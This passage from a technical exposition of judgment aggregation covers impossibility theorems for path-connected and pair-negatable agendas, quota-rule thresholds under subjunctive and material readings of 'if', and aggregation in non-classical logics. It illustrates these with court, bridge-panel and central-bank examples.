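Giving up unanimity preservation does not help much either. List and colleagues explain that, on a Boolean agenda, the only additional rules with complete and consistent results are constant rules, which return the same judgment set whatever people think. The possibilities can differ on other agendas. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's results on dictatorship to rules that need not preserve unanimity. It identifies which problems allow only dictatorial rules, among those where a combination's feasibility depends only on its number of yes answers.

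Relaxing closure allows more rules, including supermajority rules, which guarantee consistency if the threshold is high enough. But in *Judgment aggregation with consistency alone*, Dietrich and List (2007) show that dictatorship can still follow from another requirement. They require individuals and the group to be consistent, but not complete or closed. If the agenda has mild logical connections, any such rule that is also neutral between accepting and rejecting each proposition is dictatorial. Supermajority rules avoid this result because they favour rejection. With a threshold of 67 out of 100, for example, 34 people can prevent the group from accepting a proposition.

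### Where the proof fails for order filters

Monjardet found the same divide between committee rules and oligarchies by studying lattices, without using logic. In his model, people choose elements of a lattice, and the group votes on the elements that are not joins of other elements. In a lattice of order filters, each such element consists of a proposition and everything it implies, so voting on these elements is the same as voting on propositions.

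Monjardet proved in 1990 which rules treat all blocks alike, never stop accepting a block when its support grows, and accept every block that everyone accepts. If the lattice is distributive, they are exactly the committee rules. If it is not, only oligarchies meet these conditions.

The blood-type propositions r, s and t, for example, give a non-distributive lattice whose blocks are {r}, {s} and {t}. Chains of dependence connect every block of such a lattice to every other, so Monjardet can replace the first two conditions with independence and still get only oligarchies. The same is true for combining rankings or ways of dividing a set into classes.

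The court's closed judgment sets also form a distributive lattice. Its only blocks are {p} and {q}, since the whole agenda is their join. Majority voting in Monjardet's sense therefore means voting on p and q and then adding p-and-q if both pass. This gives up independence for p-and-q, so the court is not a counterexample.

With order filters, the group can vote on every proposition and still avoid oligarchy, because the overlap step needs an implication with joint premises and the original bridge agenda has none. If one majority of inspectors accepts that one cable is corroded and another majority accepts that the second cable is damaged, closure does not require the panel to accept anything more, even if the two majorities share only one inspector.

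In Dietrich and List's proof, the overlap step requires a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members. They show that if an agenda has no such set, any group of three or more people can use a rule that is not an oligarchy. In their example, a coalition wins if it contains the third person and at least one of the first two. For a panel of three, this is the rule that requires the chair and at least one other inspector. The chair wins with either colleague, but those two coalitions share only the chair, who does not win alone.

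The step showing that every proposition has the same winning coalitions also fails, because implications with a single premise work in only one direction. If one proposition implies another, any coalition that is winning for the first is also winning for the second, but the converse does not follow.

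## Which agendas force a dictatorship and which escape

With order filters, the power to make the group accept a proposition spreads only from stronger propositions to weaker ones. It can spread much further on agendas that contain negations and joint-premise implications, because one proposition can then imply another when combined with a third. How far it spreads determines whether the group can reach complete and consistent judgments without a dictator.

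### Two tests for an agenda

Let s and t be propositions on the agenda. We say that s *conditionally entails* t if s entails t together with a set of other agenda propositions that is consistent with s and, separately, with not-t. These two conditions exclude sets that contradict s and sets that entail t on their own. Ordinary entailment is the case where the set is empty. In the contract case, p conditionally entails p-and-q, with q as the other proposition.

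Mongin notes that s conditionally entails t exactly when some minimal inconsistent set contains both s and not-t, leaving aside the case where s is not-t. Each member of a minimal inconsistent set therefore conditionally entails the negation of every other member.

An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition to every other, including its own negation. Nehring and Puppe, who introduced the condition, call such agendas "totally blocked". An agenda is *pair-negatable* if it has a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we replace some two of its members by their negations. (Replacing just one member always works.)

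If an agenda has both properties, dictatorships are the only independent rules that give complete and consistent results and adopt any judgment set that everyone shares. Dietrich and List proved this in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2005), and Dokow and Holzman proved it independently. Dokow and Holzman also proved the converse, that if either property is missing, a group of three or more people can use a non-dictatorial rule that meets the same conditions. Both results build on a 2002 theorem by Nehring and Puppe, which shows that path-connectedness alone forces a dictatorship if the rule must also be monotonic.

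If an agenda is path-connected, the same coalitions win for every proposition. The argument is the same as the earlier one for Boolean agendas, except that everyone accepts the helpers instead of "p if and only if q".

Pair-negatability ensures that a winning coalition still wins when people join it. List shows this with a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate two of its members, s and t. Suppose the original coalition accepts not-t and the rest of the set, the newcomers accept not-s, not-t and the rest, and everyone else accepts not-s and the rest. Only the original coalition accepts s, so the group accepts s. The group also accepts the members other than s and t, because everyone does. It must therefore accept not-t, which is supported by exactly the original coalition and the newcomers. Monotonicity already guarantees that a winning coalition can grow and still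 win, so Nehring and Puppe, who assume it, need only one condition on the agenda.

### Agendas that escape

#### Single-premise implications

Suppose the bridge inspectors add the four negations to their original agenda, in which a implies c, and b implies both c and d. Every minimal inconsistent set is then a pair, such as {a, not-c} or {b, not-d}, so every conditional entailment holds without a helper, as an ordinary entailment. A chain of these entailments from a proposition to its own negation would make that proposition a contradiction, and the agenda contains no contradictions. The agenda is therefore not path-connected, and neither is any other agenda whose minimal inconsistent sets are all pairs.

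Majority voting works here for an odd number of inspectors, but some other rules that treat people and propositions equally do not. For example, the earlier *parity rule*, which accepts whatever an odd number of people accept, can still accept a and deny c. Suppose we know only that a rule is anonymous, independent and unanimous, treats all propositions alike, and accepts exactly one of each proposition and its negation. According to Endriss, we can then be sure its results are consistent only if no two propositions on the agenda are connected except as equivalents or as each other's negations.

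#### A conjunction

The court's agenda {p, q, p-and-q}, with negations, has the three-member minimal inconsistent set {p, q, not-(p-and-q)}. A chain leads from p to q because p together with q entails p-and-q, which entails q. A similar chain leads back from q to p, and the three negations are connected in the same way. There is also a link from p to not-q, because p together with not-(p-and-q) entails not-q.

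We cannot get from a negation back to p, q or p-and-q, because that step would require a minimal inconsistent set with negations of two different propositions, and this agenda has none. The agenda is therefore not path-connected, although it is pair-negatable, since {not-p, not-q, not-(p-and-q)} is consistent.

Endriss uses such a gap by splitting the agenda into two parts, with no chain leading from the first to the second. One person decides every question whose two answers both lie in the first part, and another decides those whose answers both lie in the second. If a question has one answer in each part, the group gives the answer in the first part unless everyone rejects it. For the court, the first part contains the negations and the second contains everything else, so every question has one answer in each part. This gives the court's earlier rule, which requires unanimity to accept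 and one vote to deny.

In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2013) study oligarchies with a *default*, a fixed judgment set that the group departs from on a question only if all the oligarchs agree. They prove that these are the only independent rules that preserve unanimity on any pair-negatable agenda where, for any two propositions s and t, chains run both ways between s and t or between s and not-t. The court's agenda meets these conditions, so the court can choose its oligarchs, but each of them will be able to block a finding of validity, breach or liability.

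#### A biconditional

Now replace p-and-q with "p if and only if q", read as classical logic reads it: true when p and q are both true or both false. Call this proposition e. A complete and consistent judgment set accepts either exactly one of p, q and e or all three. Accepting none or exactly two is inconsistent, which gives four minimal inconsistent sets:

- {p, q, not-e}
- {p, not-q, e}
- {not-p, q, e}
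- {not-p, not-q, not-e}

Any two propositions that answer different questions appear together in one of these sets, so each proposition conditionally entails every answer to the other two questions. The agenda is path-connected because we can also get from p to not-p in two steps, from p to q with the help of e and from q to not-p with the help of not-e.

But it is not pair-negatable, because each inconsistent set accepts an even number of p, q and e. Negating two members keeps that number even, so the set stays inconsistent. List reports that, up to relabelling, the only agendas that are not pair-negatable are those we can write using just "not" and "if and only if".

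The parity rule works here for an odd number of people. Each person accepts an odd number of the propositions p, q and e, so the total number of acceptances is also odd. This means that an odd number of the propositions have odd support, so the group accepts one or three of them, which is consistent.

The parity rule escapes dictatorship, but in a group of three it has the absurd result that the minority wins whenever the members disagree. The rule accepts a proposition that only one member accepts and rejects one that exactly two accept. For example, if one member accepts p, q and e, another only p, and the third only q, the group rejects p and q and accepts e, against the majority on all three. Requiring monotonicity excludes the parity rule and leaves only dictatorships.

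### Agendas that force a dictatorship

#### A conjunction and a disjunction

Suppose the court adds p-or-q to {p, q, p-and-q}. Every judge who has answered the questions about p and q has already answered this one too. But the disjunction supplies the missing way back from denial to acceptance, because someone who denies p and accepts p-or-q must accept q. A single loop now runs through all eight propositions:

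| From | To | With the help of |
|---|---|---|
| p-and-q | p-or-q | – |
| p-or-q | p | not-q |
| p | not-q | not-(p-and-q) |
| not-q | not-(p-or-q) | not-p |
| not-(p-or-q) | not-(p-and-q) | – |
| not-(p-and-q) | not-p | q |
| not-p | q | p-or-q |
| q | p-and-q | p |

The agenda is therefore path-connected. It is also still pair-negatable, because it contains the set {p, q, not-(p-and-q)}. So the only independent rules that preserve unanimity are dictatorships.

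The court's old rule leads to a contradiction in the original contract case. Judge B denies the breach and Judge C denies that the contract was valid, and one vote against each is enough for the court to deny both p and q. But all three judges accept p-or-q, so the court must accept it too.

#### Rankings of three options

When a group ranks x, y and z without ties, the issues on its agenda are whether x is above y, whether y is above z, and whether x is above z. The minimal inconsistent sets with three members are the two cycles, one with x above y, y above z and z above x, and the other with all three comparisons reversed.

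If x is above y, then x is above z, given that y is above z. Likewise, z is above y, given that z is above x. A conditional entailment can therefore replace either option in a comparison with the third option. Writing xy for "x is above y", we get the loop

xy → xz → yz → yx → zx → zy → xy

which passes through all six comparisons. The agenda is also pair-negatable. If we reverse the first two comparisons in the cycle xy, yz, zx, we get yx, zy and zx, which describe the ranking z, y, x.

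The theorem therefore implies that any independent rule that preserves unanimous rankings is dictatorial, which is Arrow's theorem for strict rankings. Independence becomes Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and unanimity preservation becomes his condition that the group follows unanimous preferences. Dietrich and List derived Arrow's theorem this way to show that preference aggregation is a special case of judgment aggregation. People had often asked whether the reverse was true.

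The derivation treats the transitivity of rankings as part of the logic. Endriss explains that putting transitivity on the agenda would give a weaker result, because Arrow's theorem holds even when everyone accepts it. The derivation also excludes ties, which Arrow allowed. Mongin describes two ways to recover the full theorem, one through Gibbard's result on oligarchies and the other through a richer model of which propositions are relevant to which. He thinks social choice theorists may find both disappointingly roundabout.

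The five agendas compare as follows, with negations included in each:

| Agenda | Path-connected | Pair-negatable | Available independent rules that preserve unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: a, b, c, d | no | yes | majority voting for odd groups, among others |
| p, q, p-and-q | no | yes | oligarchies with a default |
| p, q, p if and only if q | yes | no | parity rule for odd groups |
| p, q, p-and-q, p-or-q | yes | yes | dictatorships |
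| Strict rankings of x, y, z | yes | yes | dictatorships |

### Equal votes and vetoes

A group may want more than to avoid dictatorship, such as equal votes or the absence of vetoes. Dietrich and List determine which agendas allow each. For groups with an even number of members, an anonymous rule exists exactly when no proposition has chains running both to and from its negation. If p has such chains, the same coalitions win for p and for not-p, so an evenly split group must accept both or neither, as in List and Pettit's proof. The court avoids this problem because no chain leads from not-p to p.

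A rule gives no individual a veto if the group adopts a judgment set whenever all but one of its members hold it. If the agenda has two non-equivalent propositions with chains running both ways between them, as p and q have on the court's agenda, no such rule exists for any group size. Without such a pair, a large enough group can avoid vetoes, but it must have more members than the largest minimal inconsistent set has propositions.

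In the panel of ten engineers, for whom p and q together entailed a flood (r), no single engineer had a veto. The highest threshold was eight votes, so any nine engineers with the same judgment set would prevail. A panel of three could avoid vetoes only if two votes were enough to accept any proposition. But if each engineer then rejected a different member of {p, q, not-r}, the panel would accept all three, which are inconsistent.

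A monotonic rule is consistent exactly when it satisfies Nehring and Puppe's Intersection Property. This property requires that, for every minimal inconsistent set, however we choose a winning coalition for each proposition in it, at least one person belongs to all the chosen coalitions. The earlier condition on exclusions and the consistency condition for quota rules are special cases.

This test does not work for rules that are not monotonic. Under the parity rule, each of three judges is a winning coalition alone, so these coalitions have no member in common, yet the rule is consistent on the biconditional agenda. Dietrich and List therefore had to prove their results without the Intersection Property. They found that requiring monotonicity does not change which agendas rule out equal votes in a group with an even number of members, or which agendas force some member to have a veto.

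### Unstated agreements

So far, the group has had to respect unanimity only on propositions on the agenda, but people can also agree on propositions outside it. Suppose three forecasters judge separately whether tomorrow will be sunny, whether it will be warm and whether it will be windy. One expects sun and warmth but no wind, another sun and wind but no warmth, and the third warmth and wind but no sun. The majority forecast is sunny, warm and windy. This forecast is consistent because the three questions are logically unconnected, but every forecaster's judgments imply that the day will not be all three.

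Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, also requires that if every individual's judgment set entails a proposition built from those on the agenda, the group's judgment set must entail it too. This is equivalent to requiring the group's judgment set to always match some member's. For example, all three forecasters accept that one of their three forecasts is correct, so the group must accept this too, and a complete group forecast can do so only by matching one of the three.

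The matching member may differ from one profile to another, so the requirement alone does not impose a dictator. But Dietrich proves that the requirement and independence together impose one on every agenda except two kinds. The first kind has at most two questions, not counting tautologies and contradictions. If the number of people is odd, the majorities on the two questions share at least one person, so majority voting gives the group that person's judgment set. The second kind consists of a chain of propositions, each implying the next, together with their negations. The earlier questions about a project's cost form such a chain, and the majority view on them is always that of the member with the middle estimate.

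All five agendas in the table therefore force a dictatorship under this requirement, even the bridge agenda. If its inspectors deny whatever they do not accept, the original panel accepts by majority that some cable is corroded but denies that either the first or the second is. The panel must then conclude that another cable is corroded, which no inspector's judgments imply.

Dietrich and List consider a weaker requirement that lets more agendas escape dictatorship. It covers only unstated agreements about two agenda propositions at a time, such as "s or t" or "not both s and t". Dictatorship follows exactly when the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set with more than two members. The bridge panel can keep majority voting, because a majority of an odd group preserves any constraint on two propositions, whether or not anyone has stated it.

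Dietrich's argument for the stronger requirement is that it does not depend on the agenda's wording. A group can ask about p and q separately, or about the four combinations of their truth and falsity. The information is the same, but ordinary unanimity protects different propositions in the two cases. He acknowledges that the requirement is demanding. Everyone may accept that at least one of several propositions is true while a majority rejects each of them. People may agree on this for incompatible reasons, as the forecasters did, and it is not obvious that a group should give up voting on each question to protect their agreement.

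Dietrich also notes that the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it, can override an unstated agreement. Suppose three voters rank four options in the orders y, x, z, w; z, x, w, y; and w, x, y, z. Every voter ranks x second, so a rule that respected unstated agreements would have to put x second. The Borda rule puts x first, with six points against four for each of the others.

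### Judgments about necessity

Dictatorship can also arise when every proposition on the agenda is *modal*, meaning that it concerns what must or may be true rather than plain fact. Nagai and Ono (2026) study such agendas in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* and build one from a single proposition p by repeating the word "necessarily".

In modal logic, "necessarily p" is true if p holds in every world that counts as possible from the present one. Suppose six worlds, numbered 0 to 5, form a ring. From a starting world outside the ring, only worlds 0 and 1 are possible. From each world in the ring, only the next world is possible. At the starting world, "necessarily p" then means that p holds in worlds 0 and 1, "necessarily necessarily p" means it holds in worlds 1 and 2, and each further "necessarily" moves the pair one step around the ring. After six steps the pairs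 repeat, so the agenda has six different propositions and their negations.

Because these pairs overlap, each proposition follows from its two neighbours together but from neither alone. For example, if p holds in worlds 5 and 0 and also in worlds 1 and 2, it holds in worlds 0 and 1. Chains of conditional entailment therefore run all the way around the ring. Nagai and Ono prove that rings of many sizes lead to dictatorship, and that a similar result holds for some agendas that alternate "necessarily" and "possibly".

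The theorem assumes that the group respects unanimity and treats acceptance and denial alike. If exactly the people who accept a proposition in one profile deny it in another, the group must accept it in the first profile exactly when it denies it in the second. This condition is stronger than independence, and the result depends on it. The inconsistencies on this agenda arise when someone denies a proposition that follows from others they accept, so no chain leads from a denial back to an acceptance. The group could therefore accept a modal proposition only when everyone does and deny it otherwise. That rule is independent, consistent and not dictatorial, like the court's. Requiring the court to treat acceptance and denial alike would also leave it with only dictatorships, so the modal agenda resembles {p, q, p-and-q} more than it resembles rankings.

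### Testing and splitting an agenda

Once we have the minimal inconsistent sets, we can easily check path-connectedness by drawing an arrow for each conditional entailment and seeing whether we can follow arrows from every proposition to every other. Finding the sets is the hard part, as it is with quota rules. Endriss reports that testing whether they are all pairs is as hard as any problem in the class Π₂ᵖ. A typical problem in this class asks whether, however we fix some variables in a formula, we can choose the others to make it true. Testing whether an agenda is safe for the whole family of rules he describes, including the parity rule, is equally hard. When he wrote in 2016, nobody had determined how hard it is to test for most other commonly used agenda properties.

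A large agenda may consist of unconnected parts, and a dictatorship forced by one part need not extend to the others. Suppose the court's agenda contains p, q, p-and-q, p-or-q and an unrelated proposition t. No chain connects t to the rest, so the agenda is not path-connected, and the court can decide t by majority. But an independent rule that preserves unanimity must still have a dictator for the other four propositions.

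It also suggests a weaker condition than independence. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, call two parts of an agenda independent if every consistent and complete judgment set for one is compatible with every such set for the other. A rule is *agenda separable* if applying it separately to two independent parts and combining the results always gives the same outcome as applying it to the whole agenda. Votes on a proposition may affect the outcome for related propositions but not for unrelated ones. Every independent rule that returns a single judgment set is agenda separable, and so are several rules that are not independent.

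Some plausible rules fail even this condition. One rule measures the distance between two judgment sets by the number of questions on which they differ, and chooses the set whose greatest distance from any individual's set is smallest. In the original contract case, with the agenda {p, q, p-and-q}, the three judges' own sets tie, each with a greatest distance of 2. If the court also votes on an unrelated proposition t, which Judges A and B accept and Judge C denies, the unique winner combines C's view of the contract with A and B's view of t, since every other combination is at distance 3 or more from some judge's set. The votes on t therefore break the tie, and the court finds the contract invalid.

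Separability also reduces computation. For an agenda with 20 basic sentences, checking every combination of truth values means checking 2^20, or 1,048,576, cases. If the agenda splits into four unrelated parts with five sentences each, 4 × 2^5 = 128 cases are enough.

This does not help with rankings of three or more options, because the agenda of pairwise comparisons has no independent parts, as Lang and colleagues show. Suppose we put the comparison of x with y in one part and the comparison of x with z in another. The comparison of y with z must go somewhere, say in the first part. Someone could then rank x above y and y above z in the first part, and z above x in the second. Each part would be consistent, but together they would form a cycle.

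## When the implications are themselves put to the vote

In the examples so far, everyone except the judges who voted on the legal doctrine has agreed on which propositions follow from which, but many groups lack such agreement. Dietrich (2010), in *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, gives the example of a central bank whose three board members must judge whether growth will rise (a), whether inflation will rise (b), and whether inflation will rise if growth does (a→b).

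| | a | a→b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | no | yes | no |
| Third member | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority expects growth to rise, thinks inflation will rise if growth does, and denies that inflation will rise. Dietrich mentions an unpublished opinion poll by André Habisch, Christian List and René Schmidpeter that found a similar inconsistency. Its questions were whether the birth rate is too low for long-term economic stability, whether more immigration is needed, and whether too low a birth rate would make more immigration necessary.

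Dietrich suggests that the bank accept a and a→b only if at least three quarters of the board do, and decide b by majority. On a board of three, three quarters means everyone, so the board denies all three propositions. Whether this result is consistent depends on what it means to deny an implication.

### Two readings of "if"

On the *material* reading, which classical logic uses, "if a then b" means "not a, or b". Denying it therefore means asserting a and not-b. The board contradicts itself because it has denied that growth will rise, but has also asserted it by denying the implication.

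On the *subjunctive* reading, "if a then b" means b would be true if a were true and other things stayed as they are. A board member who denies this thinks higher growth would not bring higher inflation. She may expect either growth or stagnation, and may expect inflation to rise for some other reason. On this reading, the board's three denials are consistent.

Dietrich argues that people usually intend the subjunctive reading. On the material reading, the sentence "if the sun stops shining, we will burn" is true because the sun will not stop shining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, W. V. Quine pointed out in 1950 that every conditional about a situation that does not hold would be true on the material reading.

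Dietrich sets two requirements for a suitable reading of a→b. Accepting a→b must rule out the combination of a with not-b and no other combination of answers about a and b. Denying a→b must rule out none of them. The material reading meets only the first requirement. It allows four complete and consistent judgment sets for the central bank, only one of which denies the implication. The subjunctive reading excludes only {a, a→b, not-b} and allows the other seven possible combinations.

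#### Possible worlds

Logicians make the subjunctive reading precise with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might be. To interpret "if a were true" in a given world, they select worlds that are similar to it but in which a is true. The implication a→b is true in the given world if b is true in all the selected worlds. It is false if b is false in any of them, regardless of whether a and b are true in the given world.

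Dietrich uses a standard version of this theory called C+, which grew out of work by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Its first rule is that a must be true in every world that "if a were true" can refer to. Its second is that if a is true in the given world, that world must be one of them. Priest, in *Some New Thoughts on Conditionals*, explains that the first rule makes "if a then a" always true and the second guarantees that a and a→b together entail b.

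A *strict* implication is stronger, because b must be true in every possible world where a is true, however remote. Strict implications can be chained, so if a strictly implies b and b strictly implies c, then a strictly implies c. Subjunctive implications cannot always be chained. Suppose the bank would cut interest rates if the economy collapsed, and inflation would rise if the bank cut interest rates. It doesn't follow that inflation would rise if the economy collapsed, because the second implication concerns a rate cut in an economy much like the present one, whereas a collapse would change other things besides the interest rate.

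### Two theorems about thresholds

An *issue* is a proposition, such as a or b, that contains no "if", "and" or "not". A *simple implication agenda* consists of issues, implications from one issue to another, and the negations of both. Dietrich considers quota rules for which the thresholds of each proposition and its negation add up to n + 1. As explained earlier, such a rule accepts exactly one of the two, so we only need to check whether its results are consistent.

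On the subjunctive reading, a quota rule is consistent if and only if every implication a→b on the agenda satisfies

m(b) ≤ m(a) + m(a→b) − n

On the material reading, it is consistent if and only if every implication satisfies

m(a) = n and m(a→b) = m(b) = 1

The first condition is the one the flood panel's thresholds had to satisfy, except that the implication itself is now one of the two premises.

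#### Proof by counting

By the same count as for the flood panel, whenever the group accepts a and a→b, at least m(a) + m(a→b) − n people accept both and therefore b. If m(b) is no higher than this number, the group accepts b too.

If m(b) is higher, the group's judgments can be inconsistent. Suppose exactly m(a) people accept a and exactly m(a→b) accept the implication, with as little overlap as possible, and only those who accept both accept b. Then b misses its threshold, so the group accepts a, a→b and not-b. Each person is still consistent, because those who deny b also deny a or the implication. They can also deny all the other implications on the agenda, since this commits them to nothing about the issues.

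The inequality therefore prevents contradictions of the form {a, a→b, not-b}. To complete the proof, we show that a group with a complete judgment set cannot contradict itself in any other way. Take a complete set that contains no such triple, and imagine a world in which exactly the accepted issues are true. For each issue a, add a hypothetical world for "if a were true" to refer to, in which b is false exactly when the group denies a→b. Every denied implication is then false. Every accepted implication a→b is true, because b is true in the hypothetical world and, if a is actually true, b is actually true as well. The group's judgments are all true in the imagined world, so they are consistent.

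Longer chains require no additional inequalities. The set {a, a→b, b→c, not-c} is inconsistent, but a group with complete judgments that accepts it must also accept b or not-b. If it accepts not-b, it violates the first implication, and if it accepts b, it violates the second.

#### What the material reading adds

On the material reading, b alone entails a→b, and so does not-a. Because each entailment has a single premise, the threshold for a→b cannot exceed the threshold for b or for not-a. Combining m(a→b) ≤ m(b) with the subjunctive inequality gives m(a) = n. The threshold for not-a is then 1, so m(a→b) = 1, and the subjunctive inequality gives m(b) = 1.

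Dietrich and List had called this rule "questionable". At the central bank, it would let a single member make the board predict higher inflation. If the agenda also contains b→c, no quota rule is consistent in a group of two or more, because b would need a threshold of 1 as the conclusion of the first implication and a threshold of n as the premise of the second.

The impossibility theorems use chains of conditional entailments that lead from a denial to an acceptance. The subjunctive reading also removes these chains on a simple agenda, because every minimal inconsistent set then contains exactly one denial. The material reading supplies such a step, because anyone who denies a must accept a→b.

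The subjunctive inequality shows that Dietrich's proposal for the central bank needs a small correction for some larger boards. On a board of eight, three quarters is six members. If six accept a and six accept a→b, as few as four may accept both, which is one short of a majority for b. The same problem arises whenever the size of the board is a multiple of four. Requiring more than three quarters solves it.

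### Chains and cycles

Suppose a larger board of ten must also decide whether the bank should raise interest rates (c), and votes on b→c as well. We can arrange the issues in levels, where level 1 contains the issues that no other issue on the agenda implies. Every other issue is one level below the lowest of the issues that imply it. Here growth is at level 1, inflation at level 2 and the rate rise at level 3.

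Dietrich works out thresholds for a ten-person group and a larger agenda that also has three levels. It has 13 issues and 13 implications, so the group might have to choose 26 thresholds. Using one threshold for all implications and one for each level reduces the number to four:

| | Votes needed to accept | Votes needed to deny |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | 8 | 3 |
| Level 1 issues | 8 | 3 |
| Level 2 issues | 6 | 5 |
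| Level 3 issues | 4 | 7 |

The threshold can be at most 8 + 8 − 10 = 6 at the second level and 6 + 8 − 10 = 4 at the third. It falls by two votes at each level because the group can accept an implication that two members reject, and those two may accept the premise without accepting the conclusion.

The first level's threshold must be high enough that these reductions leave at least one vote at the third level. With an implication threshold of 8, each of the two reductions is two votes, so the first level needs a threshold of at least 5. An implication threshold of 5 is too low, because even if level 1 required all ten votes, level 2 could require at most five and level 3 could require none. An implication threshold of 6 is just high enough, since the levels could then require 10, 6 and 2 votes.

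Different implications can have different thresholds. In an example from Dietrich's *The possibility of judgment aggregation for network agendas*, ten people use a threshold of 8 for a and a→b, 6 for b and b→c, and 2 for c.

An implication's threshold is at most n, so the inequality gives m(b) ≤ m(a), and thresholds never rise along a chain. Dietrich applies this to politics, where the issues at the top of a chain are often general reasons and those at the bottom are often proposals for action. A state might require three quarters of its population to accept "the state should preserve its autonomy" but only half to accept "the state should refuse to introduce the euro". By the same inequality, it must then require at least three quarters to accept that the first is a reason for the second.

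Cycles leave much less freedom in choosing thresholds. Suppose a company's board votes on whether each of three rival firms will raise its prices, and on whether each firm's rise would lead each of the others to do the same. Thresholds can't rise along a chain of implications, and a cycle returns to where it started, so all three predictions must have the same threshold. The inequality then becomes m(a) ≤ m(a) + m(a→b) − n, which forces m(a→b) to equal n. The board therefore needs unanimity to accept any of the six implications.

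### Conjunctions and biconditionals

An implication may also have several issues in its premise. For "if a and c, then b", the implication counts as a third premise alongside a and c, so the condition becomes

m(b) ≤ m(a) + m(c) + m(implication) − 2n

For ten people, if the implication and both issues in its premise each have a threshold of 9 votes, the threshold for b can be as high as 7. If the implication is read as a material conditional, each issue in the premise again requires unanimity, and the implication and its conclusion must each have a threshold of one vote.

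A biconditional, "a if and only if b", is a cycle with two members. Accepting it requires unanimity, and a and b must have equal thresholds. If it is read as a material biconditional, no quota rule is consistent, as Dietrich and List had found for the same agenda.

When a conclusion contains several issues, implications can also entail one another. Accepting a→b and a→c, for example, commits the group to "if a, then b and c". A general theorem by Dietrich implies that every agenda made up of such implications and their issues has at least one consistent quota rule, namely the one that accepts an issue or implication only if everyone does and otherwise accepts its negation. It is the only consistent quota rule that uses the same threshold for all issues and implications.

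A single biconditional can severely restrict the other thresholds. Dietrich imagines a company board that must judge whether demand for an old brand's products is about to fall (a), whether to create a new brand (b) and whether to spend more on marketing (c). It also votes on "if a then b", "if a then b and c", and "c if and only if a". The biconditional forces a and c to have the same threshold, so c's threshold can't be set lower to allow for members who accept a but reject a connection. The board then needs unanimity for all three connections, but it can choose the threshold for a and any threshold for b that is no higher than a's.

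The court has even less freedom if it also votes on the legal doctrine that the defendant is liable (d) if and only if the contract was valid (p) and the defendant breached it (q). Accepting the doctrine requires a unanimous vote. Once the court has accepted it, d is equivalent to p-and-q, so the inequalities for the conjunction agenda require the thresholds for p, q and d all to be n. In the original contract case, the court would again deny validity, breach and liability.

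The subjunctive reading gives this court a consistent quota rule, which the material reading does not, but the rule is the same one the court had when it took the doctrine as given. Splitting the doctrine into "if d then p", "if d then q" and "if p and q, then d" would let the judges say which part they reject, but it would not lower any of the thresholds, because the same inequalities apply.

### Objections and replies

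Dietrich does not claim that the subjunctive reading makes separate votes work on every agenda. It does not help with {p, q, p-and-q}, where no proposition contains "if", with rankings of three or more options, or when a group takes the implications as fixed and votes only on the issues. There may also be no consistent quota rule if the implications contain disjunctions. The impossibility theorems remain valid, and most of them, as Dietrich points out, do not mention conditionals. The mistake was to illustrate them with agendas whose conditionals people would not normally understand as material.

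Even for the central bank, the solution depends on a disputed account of what "if" means. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theory of conditionals "a highly controversial subject" despite intensive work on it. Dietrich replies that C+ is only one suitable logic and that related versions would also do. Esteban, Palmigiano and Zhao (2016) partly support this in *An Abstract Algebraic Logic View on Judgment Aggregation*, where they show that a strict implication, in a modal logic where each world counts as possible from itself, also meets Dietrich's two requirements.

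The choice between the strict and subjunctive readings can matter when an agenda contains both a direct implication between two issues and a chain of implications linking them. Suppose a group of ten votes on a→b, b→c and a→c. If the implications are strict, the first two entail the third, so the threshold for a→c can be at most m(a→b) + m(b→c) − n. A common threshold of 8 for implications is then too high, since the limit for a→c is 6. On the subjunctive reading, implications cannot always be chained, so a threshold of 8 causes no problem.

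A different objection applies even if everyone agrees on what "if" means. A quota rule decides b by counting the votes on b, regardless of the votes on a or a→b. On the board of ten, the votes of four members are enough to make the bank favour raising interest rates, even if all ten deny that growth or inflation will rise and that either would be a reason to raise rates. The result would be consistent, but the bank would have rejected every reason on its agenda for its decision.

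Dietrich accepts that people's reasons for b are arguably relevant to the group's judgment on b, and says he does not want to recommend separate votes in general. One alternative is to vote on a and a→b and derive b from the results. He defends separate votes as harder to manipulate. When the group derives b, whoever sets the agenda can change the outcome by choosing different premises, and voters can change it by misreporting their views on the premises.

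### Other non-classical logics

Changing the meaning of "if" does not change the meaning of "and", so the discursive dilemma about p-and-q remains. In *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics*, Porello (2017) investigates whether weaker logics can avoid it. Intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every proposition is either true or false, does not avoid it. As in classical logic, majority voting is guaranteed to give consistent results exactly when no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members.

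The same is true of several logics that restrict how people may use premises. In the Lambek calculus, the order of the premises matters. In linear logic, an argument uses up its premises, so someone who spends a euro on coffee no longer has the euro. Relevant logic requires a conclusion to depend on its premises. In these logics a consistent set can have an inconsistent subset, so Porello requires every subset of a person's judgment set to be consistent. With that requirement, the familiar condition for majority voting still holds.

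Linear and relevant logic can avoid the dilemma because each has two kinds of "and". The *multiplicative* kind combines a premise for p with a separate premise for q. The *additive* kind requires the same premises to establish p and also to establish q, using every premise each time. The two premises p and q cannot do this, since neither helps establish the other. Porello proves that if a group uses only additive connectives, every minimal inconsistent set has exactly two members, so majority voting is always consistent. In linear logic, the dilemma returns if arguments may contain unused premises.

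Porello proposes judging individuals by classical logic and the group by one of these additive logics. The court could then find that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it and that the defendant is not liable, without contradicting itself. In effect, the court can no longer draw conclusions that need two premises, only those that follow from a single premise, which majorities always respect. Porello writes that discursive dilemmas are then, in a sense, "no longer construed as a problem of logical consistency". The plaintiff could still object that the court found both conditions for liability satisfied and then dismissed the claim.

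## Rules that judge propositions together

Because quota rules are independent, a board that uses them can raise interest rates after it has denied every reason on its agenda for doing so. A group that gives up independence has many more rules to choose from, and several of them always produce consistent judgments.

### For and against separate votes

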